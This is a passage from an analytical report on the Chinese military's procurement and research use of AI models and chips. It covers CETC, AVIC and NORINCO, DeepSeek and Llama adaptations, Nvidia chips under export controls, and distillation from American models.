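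These interests overlap most with the business of CETC, which advertises command systems for the army, navy and air force. The study is less informative about NORINCO and AVIC because it mostly leaves out robots and autonomous vehicles, which CSET plans to cover separately.

Most of the requests have small budgets, and many require delivery within three to six months. None is for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is mostly running trials and building prototypes, and expects some to fail. That conclusion fits the requests for new algorithms, since six months is long enough to build a demonstration but far too short to develop and test a combat system. But short deadlines are also normal for ready-made goods, so a request for a thousand security cameras may be an ordinary purchase.

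Many procurement requests exclude companies that have operated for less than three years, which works against the aim of bringing in newcomers. An older contractor can still install a young company's model, and the PLA has asked for models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023.

Probasco and colleagues do not know which requests led to working products. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, because the PLA may publish several notices about one purchase and never announce the result. Other researchers cannot easily check the individual examples, since the original notices are no longer online and CSET withholds the references.

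### DeepSeek in tenders and patents

Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for an October 2025 investigation, which TechCentral republished. A dozen 2025 tenders from PLA bodies pointed to the use of DeepSeek's models, and only one mentioned Alibaba's rival model, Qwen. Two dozen tenders and patents concerned drones that could recognize and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. In November 2024 the PLA asked for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not determine whether anyone had supplied the robot dogs, or whether all the products in the documents existed.

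Reuters also reported a claim by Xi'an Technological University that a DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. The comparison is also odd, because 48 hours would give planners only about 17 seconds per scenario, which is hardly enough time to plan.

A larger set of tenders suggests that private companies do most of this work. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private firms won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computers with Huawei processors and AI chips. Jamestown infers that the PLA's traditional suppliers could not meet the demand, but those suppliers may instead have been slower or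 more expensive, or have had little interest in small contracts.

The PLA's interest in commercial language models began before DeepSeek released R1. In November 2026, the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees found an October 2024 procurement notice for models from the Chinese developer Zhipu on a military office network. In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen.

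The committees also cite a July 10 notice for a cyber range, a training ground for computer attacks and defense, in which a DeepSeek model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found the same two phrases in a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui province. The two notices may belong to one project, in which case counting them separately would overstate demand.

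### Nvidia and Huawei chips

The PLA's AI projects still rely partly on American chips. In September 2022 the US government banned exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, processors for training and running AI models. Reuters later reviewed two years of patent applications and found 35 in which researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven defense-linked universities cited the A100. The same institutions filed 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips, which are meant to replace Nvidia's. Reuters could not tell whether the Nvidia chips had reached China before the ban. A patent that cites the A100 shows that researchers had access to one, but the finished system might run on a different chip.

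Procurement records show that demand for advanced American AI hardware continued after the ban. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for it between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024, a military unit tried to rent time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia's V100 or A100. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with the help of DeepSeek and Qwen.

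WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them list a specific chip model. Of these, 177 list the A100 and 70 list the A800, a version that Nvidia designed to comply with the first US export controls. In the largest contract, the National University of Defense Technology bought a computing cluster from the distributor Digital China for 396 million yuan (about $55 million), equal to a tenth of the value of all the AI contracts in CSET's award data.

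WireScreen describes the PLA as acquiring these chips, while The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the 540 records as requests. "Requests" is the safer word for the total because some of the tenders failed. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, concludes that the controls made chips harder and more expensive to obtain but did not cut off the PLA's access.

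Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, dismissed the quantities as tiny. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, Rizzo argued that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips. That is a fair point about training the largest models, but the PLA can download models that others have trained. The larger of the two models in the H100 request has 70 billion parameters and can run on two H100s, since it needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at standard precision.

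The extent of the PLA's move to Huawei is less clear. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at Jamestown, told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA increased its use of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, but Reuters could not confirm this. Many of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology. However, WireScreen found that military buyers often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so a "domestic" server may contain an American processor. Chinese models can also have a hidden dependence on American technology, since developers trained many of them, including DeepSeek's, on American chips and reportedly on the outputs of American models.

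Little of this evidence concerns the three groups directly, and the clearest link is to CETC's 28th institute in Nanjing. In December 2022 the US government put the institute on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations, and said it was active in developing and acquiring AI chips for China's military modernization.

### Whether fusion policy explains the pattern

McFaul and colleagues think military-civil fusion may be producing results but call its role unclear. The number of young private suppliers is what one would expect if the policy were working, and so are their founding dates. Of the nontraditional vendors, 73 were founded from 2015 to 2017, as Xi made fusion a national strategy. But China's whole technology sector was growing quickly in those years, and private companies would probably have been strong in AI anyway. The data also begin in 2023, so they cannot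 show whether the newcomers' share has risen since the reforms. Comparable figures from before 2015, or for purchases unrelated to AI, would be a better test of the policy's effect.

Some of the newcomers may also be closer to the state than they appear. McFaul and colleagues rely on what companies report about themselves, but they expect many nontraditional vendors to have indirect or hidden state ties. iFlytek Digital belonged to the AI company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among the new owners. iFlytek itself has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

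CSET's data contain no classified contracts, and the PLA seems to publish requests partly to attract outsiders. Newcomers therefore likely have a larger share of the public notices than of military AI as a whole, and CETC, AVIC and NORINCO a smaller one. The disclosed AI contracts from all suppliers total about $268 million a year, less than 1 percent of AVIC's defense revenue in the Defense News ranking. AI inside a fighter or a tank would normally fall under the contract for the weapon, which does not appear in these data.

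The notices contain even less about the AI+ drive. CSET's award data cover less than a year of the drive, and the PLA was already buying AI from CETC and its rivals before it began. An award notice lists the product and the winner but doesn't show whether the product began as one of SASAC's scenarios.

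## What research papers show

Engineers at CETC, AVIC and NORINCO publish in Chinese technical journals, often with co-authors from universities or the PLA. Their papers explain how a system works and how its designers tested it, which exhibits and contract notices seldom do. They are good evidence of what interests the groups' staff and what they can build. But all the tests described here for the three groups used simulations or simulated data.

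### CETC's satellite planner

*Retrieval-augmented Generation-based Decision Optimization Model for Satellite Mission Requirement Planning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is about turning a written request for satellite images into a workable plan that names the satellite and the sensor. Three of the four authors work at CETC's network communications academy in Shijiazhuang. The academy is almost certainly the 54th Research Institute under another name, since both are in the same city and field. The fourth author, Liu Shutong, is a captain in PLA Unit 94804 in Shanghai.

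The paper's examples are civilian, such as monitoring disasters and looking for natural resources, but the same planner could schedule reconnaissance. A joint fund of Chinese enterprises and the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a civilian funder, paid for the project. It is a small but concrete case of military-civil fusion because the fund supported a defense research institute's work with a serving officer.

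The planner uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. It converts the request, and every past mission and expert rule in its database, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It picks the records most similar to the request, and the language model drafts a plan from them. A checker then calculates a penalty for any limits the plan breaks:

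penalty = Σ λᵢ · max(0, gᵢ(y) − cᵢ)

Here gᵢ(y) is the amount of a resource, such as energy, that plan y would use, cᵢ is the limit on that amount, and λᵢ sets how heavily that limit counts. A plan that stays within every limit has a penalty of zero. Otherwise the system revises the plan and checks it again.

Ma and colleagues used 500 mission records and kept 100 of them for the test. The planner had to choose among three satellites and three sensors, and it picked the right pair 90 percent of the time. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, was right 82 percent of the time, and a program with fixed rules was right 75 percent of the time. But the planner was the slowest, taking 2.5 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the random forest and 0.5 for the fixed-rule program.

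The result is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports "absolute" improvements of 20 and 9.8 percent, but those are relative figures, and the absolute gaps are 15 and 8 percentage points. The authors acknowledge that they used simulated data because they lacked real data and computing power. The random forest also received only structured data, while the planner could use written requests and expert rules too. Some of the planner's advantage may therefore come from the extra information rather than from the language model, which the authors do not name.

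CETC's researchers are interested in swarms too. *Research Status and Prospect of Multi-domain Cluster Distributed Intelligent Cooperative Autonomous Control* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on how groups of uncrewed machines can coordinate in the air, in space and at sea. It reports no experiments of its own. Six of the seven authors work at the North China Institute of Computing Technology, CETC's 15th institute.

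### AVIC's drone swarms

AVIC's Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, where fighter designers have tried DeepSeek's models, took part in a 2024 study of drone swarms. In *Intelligent cooperative exploration path planning for UAV swarm in an unknown environment*, Wang, You and colleagues examined how several drones could explore an unmapped area together, as they might have to in search and rescue.

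The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good ones and learns to choose better. One neural network selects each drone's next move, and a second estimates how good that move is. The drones share what they have seen. The researchers trained them on randomly generated maps so that they would not just memorize one layout.

The test took place in a virtual world built with Unity, software best known for making video games. The swarm succeeded more often and finished more efficiently than drones running a non-cooperative algorithm. This comparison shows that sharing information helps, but not that this method is better than other ways of making drones cooperate.

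AVIC's part in the work may have been small. Three of the five authors, including the first, are at Tianjin University, one is at the Shenyang institute, and one is at an army aviation research institute in Beijing. Fusion policy is supposed to bring together civilian universities, arms makers and the military in this way, though the paper does not show whether the policy led to this collaboration.

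The Shenyang institute also worked with Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing, on a platform for training several learning programs at once in military simulations. *多智能体协同决策仿真平台研究与开发*, by Cheng, Chen and colleagues, describes a common interface they designed to let researchers plug in and test different learning methods. Both AVIC projects are typical of the field internationally. Most military research on reinforcement learning trains autonomous agents for uses such as drones, communication networks and training simulators, according to the systematic review *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*.

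### Llama in AVIC's and NORINCO's research

Some of the groups' researchers have built on Llama, a family of language models that the US company Meta lets people download and modify. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) collected Chinese papers that used the models. Meta's license prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce it once someone had a copy.

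AVIC's researchers used Llama 2 in an air combat simulation to study how an aircraft could protect itself by jamming enemy radar. The language model set the general approach, and reinforcement-learning agents adjusted it as the enemy maneuvered. The combination raised reward scores by about 25 to 31 percent, which Cheung interprets as more successful jamming and fewer wasted actions. The researchers choose the scale for these scores, so a 25 percent rise does not mean that the aircraft was 25 percent more likely to survive. The result also depends on how closely the simulated radar resembled a real one.

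Researchers at a NORINCO institute studied using Llama 2 for computer-generated forces, the simulated soldiers and vehicles that appear in military exercises. These forces often follow fixed scripts, which trainees can learn to predict. The researchers wanted a language model to interpret the situation, choose a course of action and vary the behavior of individual units. They drew up a training process for the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Cheung gives no test results, so the work is best treated as a proposal. If it succeeded, it would first make training more realistic rather than make weapons more autonomous.

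NORINCO has the means to do more research than this. According to 王, its Qiyuan Laboratory, founded in Beijing in 2020, covers AI from basic theory to applications.

Cheung also cites a paper in which CETC employees argued that AI could detect and give early warning of attacks on military communication networks. Cheung does not connect this paper with Llama.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced ChatBIT, the best-known Chinese military model based on Llama, in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*. ChatBIT is a chatbot for questions about military intelligence from public sources. The researchers work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University of China and two institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, not at any of the three groups. To reduce "hallucinations", the false statements that made existing models too unreliable for this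 work, they trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online.

ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot also built on Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer. A reply can therefore score well and still contain a serious factual error. Vicuna had no special training on military text, so the comparison mainly shows that such training helps a model answer military questions.

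The papers support the conclusion that researchers could adapt Llama to military subjects and get better scores in their own tests, but not Cheung's broader conclusion that adapted Llama models are improving China's defense capabilities. Cheung also writes that Chinese researchers build training data from classified documents, but the passage cites an article about policing. 王, by contrast, warns that military data is so restricted that models trained on it may hallucinate more.

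American companies have adapted Llama for defense as well. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) lists ChatBIT alongside Defense Llama, which the US company Scale AI trained to answer defense questions.

PLA researchers now have Chinese alternatives to foreign AI models. Li, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*, adapted small Qwen and DeepSeek models to pick out people, organizations, weapons, dates and places in military news. Two of the three work for a body under the Central Military Commission and the third for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. About 96 percent of the items their system extracted were correct, but it found only 74 percent of those it should have and missed more than half of the people.

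### Distillation from American models

By 2026, concern in Washington had shifted from the American models that Chinese researchers could download to those they could only query. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation, published at the end of July, into more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, a technique that trains a smaller AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common across the industry, and the dispute is about doing it without the permission of the stronger model's owner. It appeals to military users because the smaller model needs far less computing power and can run on a closed network.

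Cheung had analyzed more than 60 of the papers for the Jamestown Foundation. Reuters verified the papers and found about two dozen further cases linked to the military. Two of its examples involve American models:

- **PLA Unit 96941**, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code. It then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks.
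- **North University of China** used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate artificial training data for a program that classifies social media posts, for monitoring and content moderation.

The unit's researchers said outside models were unsuitable for classified information, but Reuters describes the code they gave GPT-3.5 as sensitive. They may have used code that was less secret to train a model that would later work on classified code.

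In two other examples, researchers used distillation to fit image-recognition models onto military hardware. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank one so that a drone could analyze video after losing its radio link. The Academy of Military Sciences ran another on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. Reuters does not say either project used an American model, and engineers often distill their own large models into smaller ones. Counting every paper on distillation as copying from American companies would therefore exaggerate the problem.

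None of these four institutions belongs to CETC, AVIC or NORINCO. North University of China has close links to the weapons industry, but Reuters does not connect the university's project with NORINCO. The examples concern the PLA and a university, and they do not show that the three groups distill American models.

Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists were systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models, which are harder to reproduce than correct answers. The two American examples do not illustrate this well, because the researchers took code summaries from one model and sample text from the other. Other papers in the collection may be better evidence.

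China has rejected the wider US accusations about distillation, saying that Washington is pursuing AI "hegemonism" and that American companies do similar things. China's foreign ministry, the PLA and OpenAI did not answer Reuters' questions about the military papers. Anthropic said it does not offer Claude commercially in China or to companies controlled by Beijing, and that it monitors for violations. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the safeguards of the original.

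### Criticism from a CETC subsidiary

The groups' employees sometimes publish criticism of their own industry. In May 2026 Gao Xufeng and Wu Ke, two strategic planners at a CETC subsidiary in Chengdu, described four obstacles to carrying out the defense industry's plans for 2026 to 2030. Their company, Sichuan Tianao Aerospace Information Technology, exports communication equipment for spacecraft and drones. According to *Can China’s aerospace industry overcome ‘execution gap’ in modernisation goals?* (Lin, 2026), the obstacles include the gap between national policy and what companies do about it, and the conflict between rigid planning and fast-changing markets such as commercial space and satellite internet.

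Gao and Wu studied a single aerospace company, and their subject was not AI. Their criticism is relevant to the AI+ drive because SASAC asked central SOEs to put AI into their plans for the same five years. AI models change even faster than satellite services, so a target set in 2026 could be out of date long before 2030. The first obstacle is also a reason not to treat a SASAC instruction as proof that a company has acted. Their account agrees with 王's criticism of the old defense groups, with the advantage of coming from inside one of them.

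### Old models and untested systems

The AI in these papers is often well behind the best available. AVIC's jamming study appeared in October 2024 and used Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023 and had since replaced with stronger versions. Unit 96941 published its work with GPT-3.5 in 2025, about three years after that model came out. *Dynamic Task Planning for Wargaming Based on Large Language Models* (Liu, Ma and Zhang, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024.

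Part of the delay comes from research and publishing. Ma and colleagues' satellite paper was published four months after they submitted it, and the experiments came earlier still. Researchers may also prefer an older, smaller model because it runs on modest hardware without an internet connection. The model in a paper is therefore a poor guide to what the institute uses today. A newer model might improve the results with little extra work, since a planner like CETC's can keep its database and checker when its language model changes.

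Secrecy also keeps the most sensitive projects out of journals, so the public papers probably overrepresent general methods and civilian examples. Failures are missing too. In each of the groups' experiments described here, the researchers' own system performed best, as one would expect if unsuccessful projects are seldom published.

Good results in simulation may not hold on real equipment. Ma and colleagues say their planner still needs testing with actual hardware connected to the simulation, to see how it performs in extreme conditions. 王 writes that outsiders cannot tell how far the PLA has progressed in using AI, and experts say the same in Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026).
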